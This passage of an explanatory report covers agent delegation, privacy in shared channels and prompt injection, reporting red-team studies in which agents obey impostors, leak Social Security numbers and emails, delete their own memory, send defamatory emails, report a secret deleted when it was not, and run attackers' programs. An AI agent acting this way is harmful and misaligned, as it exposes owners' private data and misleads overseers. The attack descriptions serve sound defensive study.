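If the software sends no actor token, the agent can only impersonate the manager. The calendar's log would then attribute the change to the manager, and nobody could use it to tell the agent's mistakes from the manager's. With an actor field, the log can show that the agent made the change on the manager's behalf. The service could also treat the agent and the manager differently, perhaps letting only the manager delete events.

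South and colleagues give a medical example of why a service may need to distinguish an agent from its user. A doctor's AI agent signs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as the doctor. One record includes a specialist's video assessment, but the agent can only read text. It makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had had information about the agent's limits, it could have requested that a person review the video.

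Many personal agents act as their owners. When a dot signs in to a website with its owner's login, its activity appears under the owner's account. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* describes dots as "an extension of you", whereas the specialist dots for companies have their own identities. Using the owner's login is practical because websites don't have to change anything. A separate identity only helps if the service recognises it, and McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing specifications represent agents inconsistently. Under McGuinness's draft, each token would separately identify the registered app, the person who gave the authority and the agent using it.

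### When an agent delegates further

Suppose the launch agent asks a helper to look for old dates in the document. The helper only needs to read one file, so Tomašev and colleagues would have the launch agent pass on only that right. They suggest a read-only token limited to one Google Drive folder. Each later agent could restrict the token further before passing it on. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), cryptography can stop later agents from expanding such permissions, but a model may still choose the initial scope. If that model grants too much access, the cryptography won't correct it.

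Token Exchange allows this kind of narrowing but lets each authorisation server set the policy. The rules for scope, expiry and withdrawal have some awkward consequences.

**Scope.** When software requests several rights at several services in one token, the request covers every right at every service. Suppose the launch agent's three services all use scopes called "read" and "write". A single request for both scopes at all three services covers six rights, but the agent needs only five. The sixth is the right to post in the team channel, which the manager wanted to exclude. Separate requests for each service avoid this problem.

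The new token expires on its own schedule, and extending the original token doesn't extend it. Jones and colleagues give examples that last a minute and an hour. But a server can also issue a refresh token, so that software can keep getting new access tokens when the user is absent and the original credential is no longer valid. Persistent agents often run under those conditions, so a short token lifetime offers little protection if the helper also has a refresh token.

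**Withdrawal.** Cancelling the original token doesn't automatically cancel tokens that came from it. If the launch agent gets its helper a one-hour token at 2:50 and the manager disconnects the launch agent at 3:00, the helper may be able to read the document until 3:50. Some systems cancel the later tokens too, but the standard doesn't require it. Tomašev and colleagues propose cancelling active tokens throughout the chain as soon as monitoring detects suspicious behaviour.

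Withdrawing authority is more complicated when agents share a helper. If the launch agent and a budget agent both use it, disconnecting the launch agent shouldn't stop the budget work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes VERA, a system that cancels individual links in the network of permissions. A shared helper remains available as long as one independent line of authority still leads to it.

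A token can also list earlier agents in nested actor fields, but only for information. Jones and colleagues require the receiving service to base access decisions on the token's main fields and the current actor. The document service could therefore record that the request came through the launch agent, but refusing the request for that reason would violate the standard. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving or validating the path of delegation. The draft proposes six alternatives, which differ in features such as how much of the path a service can see.

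Even a perfect record of permissions wouldn't correct a misunderstood goal. If the launch agent takes "probably slip to the 21st" as a decision, its helpers may change every date without questioning it. Tomašev and colleagues warn that agents tend to carry out any request that breaks no firm rule, so small misunderstandings can spread down a chain of agents. They propose that agents challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person. South and colleagues suggest that a helper first send back a precise account of what it thinks it may access, for either the user or the first agent to approve. I think the user's approval is a much better check, since the first agent may have caused the misunderstanding. But a user who has to approve every handover benefits less from delegating.

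### Withholding sensitive accounts

The simplest way to limit an agent's authority is to follow Anthropic's advice and keep computer use out of banking, healthcare and government apps. This works even if the model misreads an instruction or a web page misleads it. However, the agent then can't help with those accounts, or offer the kind of unprompted help that TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* praises most.

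Withholding sensitive information and accounts makes little difference to many jobs. The launch agent doesn't need the manager's bank account, and an agent looking for a price-match refund needs the receipt rather than the card. But an agent that handles household bills can't pay them without some way to spend money. Withholding also protects people less than they may expect if the agent can read their email, which often contains bank statements, medical appointments and password-reset links.

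A spending cap is a reasonable middle course for payments. Tomašev and colleagues describe AP2, a protocol in which a person signs a mandate that lets an agent spend up to a fixed budget. The agent can still buy the wrong thing, but the budget limits the loss. They would also allow standing permissions for routine, reversible work, but suggest that access for sensitive work last only as long as the task, with a person's approval where appropriate.

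Medical records are harder to protect this way, because a disclosure can't be capped or refunded like a payment. Once an agent has sent a diagnosis to the wrong person, ending its access doesn't undo the disclosure. I would therefore follow the advice to withhold health accounts in most cases, and be more willing to allow payments with a firm spending limit.

Advice about existing accounts also leaves out the accounts an agent can create. Luo's agent opened a dating profile without needing his bank login or medical records, so he needed a limit on where it could register in his name.

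## Shared channels and screens: who may instruct the agent and what it reveals

The launch agent can use the designer's post that the launch will "probably slip to the 21st" as evidence about the date, even though the designer isn't its owner. But if the designer asks it to cancel the press briefing, or asks what the manager is doing on Thursday, the agent has to decide whether the designer is allowed to give that instruction or receive that information.

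An agent's reply can reveal private information even when the request is harmless. Suppose the manager lets the agent read a private calendar so that it can schedule meetings around appointments. The agent might then tell the whole team that Thursday won't work because the manager is at a clinic. This would break no access rule, because the agent had permission to read the entry. The limits that South and colleagues propose control what an agent can read, but not who reads its replies.

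Who may instruct an agent depends on the product. A personal dot has one owner, even in a busy Slack channel. Digital Matters' *What Are Grok Team Bots?* (2026) describes an xAI agent that a team shares in Slack and in an app, so one member's reasonable request may conflict with another's. Holt's *ChatGPT Space is a shared hub for work projects* (2026) describes an OpenAI product that brings personal agents into a shared workspace. Sharing can also expose earlier conversations, as with OpenClaw 2.0's shared sessions.

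People in a channel may also act on the agent's advice. According to Particle.news' *Meta Marks AI Agent Mishap as Sev 1*, an internal agent at Meta answered a forum question without authorisation, and its advice was wrong. An employee who followed the advice widened access to internal and user-related data for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, but said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had taken no technical action beyond posting. Restricting the agent's access to data wouldn't have prevented the incident, because the employee made the change.

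### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave twenty AI researchers two weeks with a group of OpenClaw agents and encouraged them to break the agents however they could. Each agent ran around the clock on its own virtual machine, with 20 GB of storage and an email account, and took instructions through Discord, a chat service. It could run any command, in some cases as administrator, and edit any file in its workspace, including its own standing instructions.

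Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5 and shared one Discord server. Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. An agent's owner was the person who had set it up and controlled its machine. Everyone else, including colleagues in the same lab, was a non-owner.

The agents were less independent than this set-up suggests. Scheduled tasks often failed to start, and the agents kept asking for detailed instructions even after their owners told them to act on their own. People prompted most of what the agents did, so the study is much better evidence about how agents respond to people than about what they do unattended.

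### Obeying people who weren't the owner

The agents Mira and Doug ran commands, listed files and transferred data for non-owners, usually as long as the request didn't look harmful. Some of these requests had no apparent purpose but used computing the owner was paying for. Doug was sometimes warier and refused when a non-owner asked it to arrange a meeting with its owner, but it gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

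Ash gave away far more when a non-owner complained about a technical problem with emails, blamed Ash and said that time was running out. Ash handed over a list of 124 emails, with senders and subjects, although most had nothing to do with this person. It then supplied the full text of nine unrelated emails.

Non-owners could also use up an owner's resources:

- One asked Ash and Flux to keep replying to each other. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short novel. The cost was probably small, but the agents also found themselves new work, designing a protocol for coordinating with each other.
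- Another sent large attachments until the email server stopped working. The agents didn't warn the owner that storage was filling up.

The hardest case to judge began with a mistake by Ash, which had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. When one of them complained, Ash offered to remove that researcher's name. This would have been a fair remedy, but the researcher rejected it and kept demanding more. Ash deleted all the researchers' names from its memory files and agreed to leave the server, but refused to delete its main memory file. It also announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote, because it had no way to mute anyone. After more than an hour, the owner ended the dispute by telling Ash it could stay.

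The researcher deserved a remedy, but being wronged by an agent doesn't make someone its principal. Shapira and colleagues argue that the agents had no reliable way to represent whom they served, whom they were talking to and who else their actions might affect. The agents tended to satisfy whoever had spoken most urgently, recently or forcefully. The standing instructions named an owner, but the model could not verify that a message came from that person.

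### The owner's name in a new channel

Ash recognised an impostor in one Discord channel but obeyed the same person in another. In the first, a non-owner took the owner's display name, and Ash refused to cooperate because the account's permanent ID was wrong. When the impostor wrote in a new private channel, Ash had no record of the earlier exchange and relied on the name and tone. It deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and records of people, and gave the impostor administrative access.

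After the two weeks ended, a researcher again used a false identity, this time to tell Ash about an invented emergency in which a named person was planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts. It also tried to post on Moltbook, the social network for agents, and failed only because its account was suspended for an unrelated reason. Restoring a backup can recover deleted files but can't undo the harm from a defamatory email that people have already read.

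Shapira and colleagues suggest including the owner's permanent Discord ID in the agent's standing instructions. This would probably have prevented the impersonation on Discord, but an agent that also works by email and text message needs a reliable identifier for each service. The harness could provide stronger protection by checking the account ID itself and blocking privileged tool calls requested by anyone but the owner, so that this check doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

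OpenClaw's gateway checks whether a sender has access to the agent. In a shared channel that isn't enough, since the designer should be able to talk to the launch agent without being able to shut it down. The harness would need separate permissions for each person, or at least for owners, colleagues and guests. Even then, a genuine colleague could unknowingly pass on a bad instruction, such as one planted in a shared file.

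### Private information in the replies

The researchers gave Jarvis a fictional owner and put a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details in its mailbox. Jarvis refused when a non-owner asked directly for the Social Security number. But when asked for the emails themselves, it returned both the Social Security and bank account numbers unredacted. The numbers were in a routine exchange about a refund for shoes, and Jarvis included the earlier message to give context to the shop's reply.

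Jarvis left some emails out of its first answer, but when the non-owner asked it to check, it returned all 18 conversations from the previous 12 hours. One contained a personal secret about someone other than the owner. People who email a friend don't usually expect the friend's agent to read the message, let alone pass it to a stranger.

Ash had trouble keeping track of who could read its messages. It agreed to keep a non-owner's password secret, then wrote in a public Discord channel that it would "reply silently via email only", which revealed that there was a secret. The non-owner asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting single messages, so after asking for confirmation it wiped its own email set-up, and its owner had to reinstall it. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the online mailbox.

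Hiding a model's reasoning from the chat doesn't solve this problem, because agents also disclosed information in files they wrote, summaries of tool results and posts to the wrong channel. Shapira and colleagues think developers can fix some of this with better engineering, such as a private workspace. They are less confident about getting agents to recognise which outputs other people can see.

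Checking outgoing messages with ordinary software could help here. Jarvis's refusal depended on how the non-owner worded the request, but the software can search a reply for bank account numbers regardless of that wording. It would be much less useful for the manager's clinic appointment, which is sensitive in the team channel but fine in a message to the manager.

### Requests the agents refused

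The researchers also described five kinds of test in which the agents mostly held out:

| What the agent was asked to do | What happened |
|---|---|
| Send an email with a forged sender address | It refused, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise |
| Change the bank details in a stored email | Jarvis refused to edit the mail server's files directly |
| Send other agents a message with harmful instructions | The agent refused, including when the instructions were encoded or inside an image |
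| Move a file for a non-owner | Doug refused and Mira complied, but Mira became more cautious after Doug warned it |
| Stop trusting the owner's accounts because a thief had taken them over | Doug and Mira both refused |

Jarvis protected the emails from changes after it had already given a stranger their contents. It may have recognised tampering as harmful more easily than disclosure, which looked like ordinary help with email.

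Doug and Mira's refusal in the last test is less reassuring than it looks. They checked whether a thief controlled their owner's accounts by asking the owner on Discord, which was one of those accounts. A thief would have given the same answer as the owner. The agents then took each other's agreement as further support, although both were relying on the same Discord account. They also rejected every other proof of identity the sender offered, which was sensible against an impostor but would have left a real owner with no way to regain control.

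Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because Shapira and colleagues didn't document every unsuccessful attempt. They were looking for weaknesses, and one clear example is enough to show that a weakness exists. Several researchers failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded, so a single refusal is weak evidence that an agent is safe.

The study also can't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 was safer than Kimi K2.5. Ash and Jarvis, which used Kimi, made the worst disclosures, but the researchers tested the agents in different ways. All six agents were early prototypes with no restrictions on their tools. Commercial agents have more safeguards, such as Muse's checker for interactions with the outside world, and most colleagues aren't trying to break them. But commercial agents also have many more users, so even a rare failure could affect a lot of people.

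### What a screenshot takes in

Computer use is another way private information can reach a channel. Suppose the designer asks whether the manager is free on Thursday afternoon. The agent needs only the manager's busy times, but it may receive more, depending on how it looks them up.

| How the agent checks | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Screenshot of the manager's desktop | All visible appointments, with titles and names, plus any notification or open message |
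| Calendar connector, full entries | Titles, guests and notes for the events it requests |
| Calendar connector, busy times only | Start and end times |

If the agent sees only busy times, it can't reveal the clinic appointment, however cleverly somebody asks. If it sees a screenshot, the manager has to rely on it to leave the appointment out. Closing sensitive files beforehand, as Anthropic advises, helps with what is already on the screen, but not with a message that arrives while the agent is working. The person who sent that message had no chance to object. The harness also adds each screenshot to the conversation, so a notification visible for five seconds may remain available to the model for the rest of the job.

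An agent with its own desktop or cloud browser doesn't see the manager's notifications. But if it signs in to the manager's webmail there, its screenshots will show the inbox.

Connectors expose less than screen access only if the agent requests particular fields. Jarvis worked through an email interface but still disclosed the Social Security number because it fetched and returned whole messages. A calendar connector that can return only full entries would likewise show the agent the clinic appointment.

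In *Towards Computer-Using Personal Agents*, Bonatti, Domingue and colleagues (2025) propose giving screen-operating agents access to a separate store of the user's personal data. To fill in a delivery form, for example, an agent could get the address from the store instead of searching the user's email. They argue that users would have better control over their data and that agents could do more tasks that require it. Agents belonging to different people could also work together, perhaps to find a meeting time without anyone sharing their full calendar.

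The store would limit what an agent deliberately looks up, but it wouldn't remove anything from the screen. Once the agent had typed the address into the form, it would appear in the next screenshot. The user would also have to keep the store up to date, or the agent might go back to the inbox.

### How Muse's shared conversations became public

In October 2026 the security firm Claroc found that strangers could open conversations that Muse users had shared by link. Muse's sharing feature created a web page that anyone with the link could open. The link included a long random string that was impractical to guess, but Claroc didn't need to guess it because Meta had put it in the wrong part of the address.

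When someone opens a web page, the browser looks up only the hostname, the part of the address before the first single slash, in DNS, the internet's directory. Some companies record these lookups and sell access to searchable databases of them. As TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains, Muse put both the random string and a descriptive title in the hostname. Once a recipient opened a link, the whole hostname could end up in one of these databases. The researchers wrote that "it took one query," in a passage that Slashdot's *Meta Muse Exposes Users' Personal, Business Secrets When They Share Conversations* (2026) reproduces from Ars Technica.

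That query led to more than 6,800 hostnames. Claroc opened a few hundred of the pages, generally without an account, and most were unremarkable. The sensitive ones included a small-business owner's loan application, a revenue review marked for a chief executive, and a property investor's addresses, mortgages and income. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Caught Leaking Users' Intimate Personal Information* (Wilkins, 2026) also mentions bank transactions.

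The 6,800 figure is therefore a count of links, and the number of sensitive conversations is unknown. Claroc didn't contact the people involved, some of whom may have been happy for anyone to read their pages. The firm found no evidence of misuse but couldn't rule out that somebody else had found the links first.

Claroc reported the problem to Meta's bug-bounty programme on 8 October. Meta has since paused sharing while it reviews the report and considers changing how people can discover the links. Radar Digital's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after privacy flaw* (2026) reports that 40 pages tested after the suspension no longer opened. Their addresses and titles were still in the DNS records, though. A title that mentions a loan application or a house sale reveals something about the user even if the page is gone.

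Muse's users asked for a link, and the fault was in how Meta built that link, not in Muse misjudging its audience as Ash had. Sharing made the conversation available outside Muse's virtual machine, so the container and credential store on that machine couldn't protect it.

Other AI products have had similar problems for different reasons. In June 2025, some users of the Meta AI app accidentally published conversations that included addresses and details of court cases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Users of new Meta AI app unknowingly make chatbot logs public* (2025). Schneier on Security's *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* describes shared Claude conversations that reportedly included private keys to cryptocurrency wallets. Anthropic responded that people choose to make shared conversations public and that it doesn't give search engines a list of them.

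In its answer, Anthropic describes the setting accurately but expects a lot from users. Law firm Mishcon de Reya's *think before you link* notes that people may reasonably take "anyone with a link" to mean only the people who receive it. It recommends clear warnings, secure defaults and separate options for sharing privately and publishing. It also warns that asking search engines to skip a page does not replace access controls. Muse's instructions to web crawlers, for example, had no effect on the DNS records. Requiring readers to sign in with an approved account would have kept the pages closed even after Claroc had the addresses.

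### What carries over between channels

OpenAI promotes continuity between channels as a benefit of Dots. *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese launch page, explains that owners can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, text messages, Slack and Teams, and that it learns their preferences and ways of thinking as they work together. A new dot also starts with context from the owner's ChatGPT memory. If an owner has discussed a health problem or a job search with ChatGPT, the dot they bring into Slack may already have that information.

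Muse has a simpler arrangement. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes a chat interface similar to a text thread. The agent has fewer channels to mix up, but it keeps the owner's files and data, so when the owner asks in that same thread for something to send to a friend, it can draw on months of material.

The experience with Ash suggests that an agent should carry some information from one channel to another, but not all of it. Ash forgot its suspicion of the impostor when the conversation moved to a new channel. The agent should retain that kind of security warning in every channel, but private facts should usually stay in the channel where it learned them. Its memory therefore has to treat the two differently.

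Deletion is just as hard to get right. After Ash removed the complaining researcher's name from its memory files, a second researcher found that it could still identify this person, because the current session contained the earlier conversation. Claude Cowork also left helper agents' records on the Mac after a user had deleted the session. To know how long an agent keeps something, an owner would have to check the memory files, the session history, the logs and whatever the agent has posted in Slack or sent by email, where those services set the retention period.

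By default, each member of an eligible workspace can create one personal dot, but OpenAI lets administrators of Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces opt out. Encryption settings and rules about where a company's data must stay can make a workspace ineligible.

An administrator who can turn dots off cannot necessarily read what they have stored. If an employee's work dot can see private messages, a record that helps the company investigate a mistake may also contain those messages. Employees should find out who can open the record before they connect a personal account.

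## Prompt injection: hostile instructions in what the agent reads

In a prompt injection, an attacker leaves an instruction in something the agent will read, such as a web page or a shared file. Most of the people who misled the agents in *Agents of Chaos* wrote to them directly instead. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes prompt injection as social engineering, because a third party misleads the model through the content of its conversation, much as a phishing email misleads a person. In one of OpenAI's examples, an email leads an agent to look for its owner's bank statements and send them to the attacker. The agent needs no new permission, because the owner had already given it access to the mailbox.

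### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Ordinary programs can keep commands and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer in a database, it can send the command and the customer's name separately, and the database won't run the name as a command, whatever it contains. A language model has no separate channel for data, because the harness sends it everything in one package. Harnesses label the parts, and developers train models to give the owner's messages more weight than a web page. But the model learns this as a tendency, which may fail on text unlike anything in its training.

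The model can't ignore every instruction in outside content. A dot claiming a price-match refund has to read the shop's policy and do what it requires, perhaps filling in a form and attaching a receipt. An attacker's text on the same page may look like a step in the refund process, so the model has to judge which steps serve the owner's goal.

Hostile text can reach an agent in several ways:

| Route | Who can put text there | What the model receives |
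|---|---|---|
| Web page | The site's operator, and anyone who can post a comment or review | The page's text, or a screenshot of it |
| Email | Anyone who knows the address | The message, and any attachment the agent opens |
| Shared document | Anyone who can edit the file, and whoever supplied it | The parts of the file that the agent reads |
| Screen | Whoever controls a visible window, pop-up or notification | A screenshot, from which the model reads the words |

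Email is particularly exposed because an attacker can send text directly to a chosen target, whereas an attacker using a web page has to wait for the agent to visit. To cover the screen, a filter has to check images as well as text.

### Three conditions for data theft

The programmer Simon Willison has a simple test for whether an injection could steal data. He calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta", a term that the security company Superagent (2025) also uses. An agent is at risk when:

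1. it can read private data;
2. it reads untrusted content;
3. it has a way to send data out.

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data only if the agent reads untrusted content, has access to private data, and can send data out. The untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions, the private data is what the attacker steals, and the agent's ability to send data out is how the attacker receives it.

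The agent claiming the television refund meets all three conditions. It can read the receipt in its owner's mailbox, it reads the shop's website, and it can submit a form. Most useful errands involve all three. The conditions don't have to hold at the same moment. A persistent agent may read a contract in the morning and a hostile web page in the afternoon, while the contract is still in its conversation history.

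Developers often overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out. An agent without email may still be able to fill in a web form, edit a shared calendar or request a page from an outside server. According to Blockchain News, OpenAI's Safe Url safeguard detects when a manipulated agent is about to send conversation data to a third party. It then either shows the user exactly what data would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

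Meta turned the idea into a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. An agent working without supervision should have at most two of three properties: it processes untrusted input, it can reach sensitive data or systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because an agent that can't send anything out could still do harm, for example by deleting its owner's files. The rule's great advantage is that it doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack. But it is very demanding, since a personal agent that reads email, browses the web and sends replies has all three properties.

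### A small risk, many times over

If an agent resists 99% of injections, the probability that at least one succeeds in 100 independent exposures is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. In general, if each exposure succeeds independently with probability p, the agent resists all n exposures with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Success rate per exposure | 10 exposures | 100 exposures | 1,000 exposures |
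|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

Only hostile items count as exposures, and most of what an agent reads is harmless. Suppose one item in a thousand contains an injection. A chatbot that reads five web pages a day would take about 55 years to reach 100 exposures. A persistent agent that reads 200 emails, messages and pages a day would take 500 days.

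Exposures often aren't independent, though. If a spammer sends the same email 100 times, an agent will probably treat most of the copies alike. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one email in a hundred always works and the rest never do. The average success rate per exposure is still 1%, but an agent that receives 100 copies of one randomly chosen email has a 1% chance of being hijacked rather than 63%. The formula therefore overstates the risk to a single owner when exposures tend to succeed or fail together. However, many owners use the same model, so an email that works on one agent may work on thousands of others on the same day.

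The success rate can also change over time. It rises if the attacker learns from failures, or if the agent saves hostile text in a memory file and reads it again. It falls when the developer notices an attack and blocks it, though the first victims still lose their data. Willison likes OpenAI's investment in rapid response because a company that runs a central service can watch for new attacks across all its users. People who run OpenClaw on their own laptops have no central operator to do this.

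### A hostile colleague in the shared folder

Agents that work in companies read files that many employees can edit. In *APEX-Harm*, Yang, Bibi and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of those employees is hostile. They built 180 attacks around 15 tasks from investment banking, law and management consulting. Each task came with 115 to 328 files, plus email, calendar and chat. The attacker could write to shared locations but couldn't open the protected information, so the attacker needed the agent to disclose it or to use its own authority. The researchers tested twelve models once on each attack.

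In some attacks, the attacker planted hostile text in files and messages. In others, the files changed while the agent was working. In a third of the cases, the user unknowingly asked the agent to run a program that the attacker controlled.

| Model | Planted text: attack success rate | Attacker's program, run at the user's request: attack success rate | All 180 attacks: attack success rate | Average task score |
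|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 7% | 3% | 8% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 50% | 20% | 77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 80% | 28% | 76% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 67% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3% | 97% | 42% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37% | 67% | 46% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 43% | 73% | 47% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 27% | 73% | 47% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17% | 100% | 52% | 78% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 67% | 83% | 57% | 82% |
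| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27% | 100% | 57% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 50% | 80% | 58% | 79% |

The program column covers the 30 cases where the attacker supplied a general-purpose program. In another 30 cases, the attacker replaced a program made for the task, and those attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average.

Several recent models are very good at ignoring planted text. GPT-6 Astra followed none of it, but it ran the attacker's program in a harmful way 80% of the time. Opus 5 was the only model that did well against both kinds of attack. Training a model to distrust text in files doesn't help much against harmful programs, because the user has asked for the program and the harm is in what it does. These attacks usually succeeded when an agent ran a program without inspecting it. Yang and colleagues recommend that safeguards inspect programs before they run, and verify that any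 program that requests sensitive information or tries to send messages is authorized to do so.

Some attack success rates are low mainly because the model rarely read the hostile text. When the attacker changed the text of files during the task, attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Luna 13% of the time. But Luna read the hostile text in only 13% of those runs, so it seems to have obeyed the text whenever it found it. Luna also had by far the lowest task score, and a more capable model would have opened more files. Astra read the hostile text in only 17% of its runs under the same attack, or about five out of 30, so the fact that no attack succeeded is weak evidence of good judgement.

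An owner can't detect these attacks by checking whether the work is good. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced the best work of the twelve models, but a third of the attacks on it succeeded. A banker could receive a correct valuation and not know that the agent had also given it to a colleague outside the deal.

The agents were much more careful about data leaving the company than about data moving inside it. They often refused to send information by email or to an outside link, but would put a passphrase in a shared folder or details of the task in a calendar event. The hostile colleague could read both, so a company applying Willison's third condition should count shared folders and calendars as ways for data to get out.

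The results are better evidence of differences between kinds of attack than of the exact risk from any model. Zero successes in 30 cases is consistent with a true success rate of nearly 10% at the 95% confidence level. The attackers also never adapted to a model's defences. On the other hand, the study gave them considerable help that a stranger would usually lack, including write access to shared files and sometimes knowledge of the task.

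### Harm from harmless requests

An agent can also cause harm without following an injected instruction. Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) wrote 300 tasks for *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* in which the user's request is innocent but something on the screen, or a consequence of the work, makes it dangerous. For example, an agent might enter its user's details on a phishing site, or forward a document without noticing that it contains passwords. The agents worked from screenshots in eight applications, including a browser, a spreadsheet and a simulated Gmail.

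The open-source agents from the EvoCUA, OpenCUA and UI-TARS families did harm in more than 90% of tasks and never explicitly refused. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did harm in 73% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 in 48%. The rate for Opus 4.5 was 55% when the threat was already in the environment and 40% when the agent's own actions created the problem.

These rates look worse than those in APEX-Harm partly because of how the researchers counted. They ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if any run did harm. Sonnet's 73% could therefore reflect a per-run rate anywhere from 24%, if each affected task went wrong once, to 73%, if each went wrong every time. The Claude models, from the 4.5 generation, are also much older than those in APEX-Harm. Only the 50 pop-up tasks closely resemble prompt injection. In those, the agent had to decide whether to trust a misleading window, and Sonnet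 clicked the trusting option in 94% of tasks and Opus in 44%.

The study's most useful finding for persistent agents is that the models' safety training mainly took effect in the first few steps and seldom did so again later. A persistent agent may still have hours of work ahead at that point, when a chatbot would often have finished.

When Ding and colleagues divided the work between a lead agent and a helper that operated the screen, using Sonnet for both, the harm rate rose from 73% to about 91%. A helper may receive only an innocent-looking part of the job, such as opening a page and filling in its form, without the context that would make the request look suspicious.

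In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Meta studied harm that builds up across services. They tested personal agents in a simulation with 30 services and 914 tools, including ones for email, files and payments. In one case, a user asks an agent to email a report to a client, and an internal report leaves the company. Each tool call was allowed, so checking calls one at a time would not have prevented the leak.

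| Model | Scenarios | Scenarios that ended in harm |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 250 | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 250 | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 250 | 19.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 250 | 31.6% |

This "harmful path rate" covers twelve causes of harm, only one of which is prompt injection, so it isn't an attack success rate for prompt injection. The researchers also built the scenarios to produce harm, so the rate doesn't show how often ordinary errands go wrong. The figures depend heavily on how harm was judged. Two models had to agree that a scenario had ended in harm, and accepting either model's opinion would have raised the rates by 15 to 30 percentage points. A model also simulated the services, each agent had only one run per scenario, and DeepSeek could see at most 256 of the tools. The gap between Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 is large enough to take seriously, but the order of the two agents in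 the middle is uncertain.

### One web page and Muse's private chats

In November 2026 the security firm NebuSec showed that a single malicious web page could copy a Meta Muse user's private conversations and stored memories to an outside server without triggering an approval prompt. The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the attack could also alter those conversations and memories, and that the researchers extended it to the credentials for the user's connected accounts. The researchers didn't reach other users' machines. NebuSec carried out the attack in a laboratory. It says Muse's team fixed all the weaknesses before NebuSec published its findings, but Meta had not publicly confirmed the fixes when the article appeared.

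The attack began with a web page, but the researchers got in through browser software rather than a prompt, according to KIberblick's German article *Meta Muse* (2026). It therefore wasn't a prompt injection in the usual sense, and a model that ignored every hostile instruction would still have been vulnerable. The case also shows the limits of keeping credentials outside the agent's container but on the same virtual machine, as Meta did.

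### Training, labels and filters

Developers' first defence is to train the model to resist prompt injection. Meta trained Muse's model to be aware of such attacks during long jobs, according to Sheasha, and OpenAI wants its models to carry on with the user's task even when someone tries to mislead them. Judging by APEX-Harm, this training works fairly well against planted text. Such attacks succeeded in half the cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash, 37% against 3.7 Flash and none against 3.8 Flash. Training also covers every channel the model reads and requires no setup by the owner.

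OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than crude attempts to override the model's instructions. A model can learn to recognise a suspicious phrase much more easily than a plausible request from someone who shouldn't be making it. In APEX-Harm, some agents questioned an injected instruction but then accepted the work-related excuse that came with it.

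Another defence is for the harness to label untrusted text, so that the model doesn't have to guess which parts came from outside. This takes little effort, but the label is only more input for the same model, which can still misjudge the labelled text. Labels are also hard to maintain in persistent agents. If an agent summarises a hostile email in its notes and the harness later loads those notes as background, the email's instructions may then look like the agent's own. Yang and colleagues recommend tracking where each instruction came from, which would have to include copies and summaries.

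A separate model, called a classifier, can check text for attacks before the agent acts on it. In 2025, Meta released LlamaFirewall, an open-source set of these tools. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, it reduced the success rate of attacks from 17.6% to 1.7% in tests. One of its classifiers detected 97.5% of the attacks in a private dataset while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless text.

If one item in a thousand is hostile, a classifier with a 1% false-alarm rate will flag about ten harmless items for every real attack. The owner of an agent that reads 200 items a day would get two false alarms daily and would soon learn to dismiss them. The developer could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks.

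Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* also points out that a small classifier used as a filter may fail to understand a hidden instruction that the more capable main model can follow. A classifier as capable as the main model would slow down every request and use more computing. Red Hat compares these filters to the firewalls that companies put in front of websites, which are a useful safety net against known attacks but don't make an insecure application secure. The comparison seems about right for agents. Filters are worth having, and Muse uses them, but they aren't a reason to give an agent more access.

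### The newest figures, and attackers who adapt

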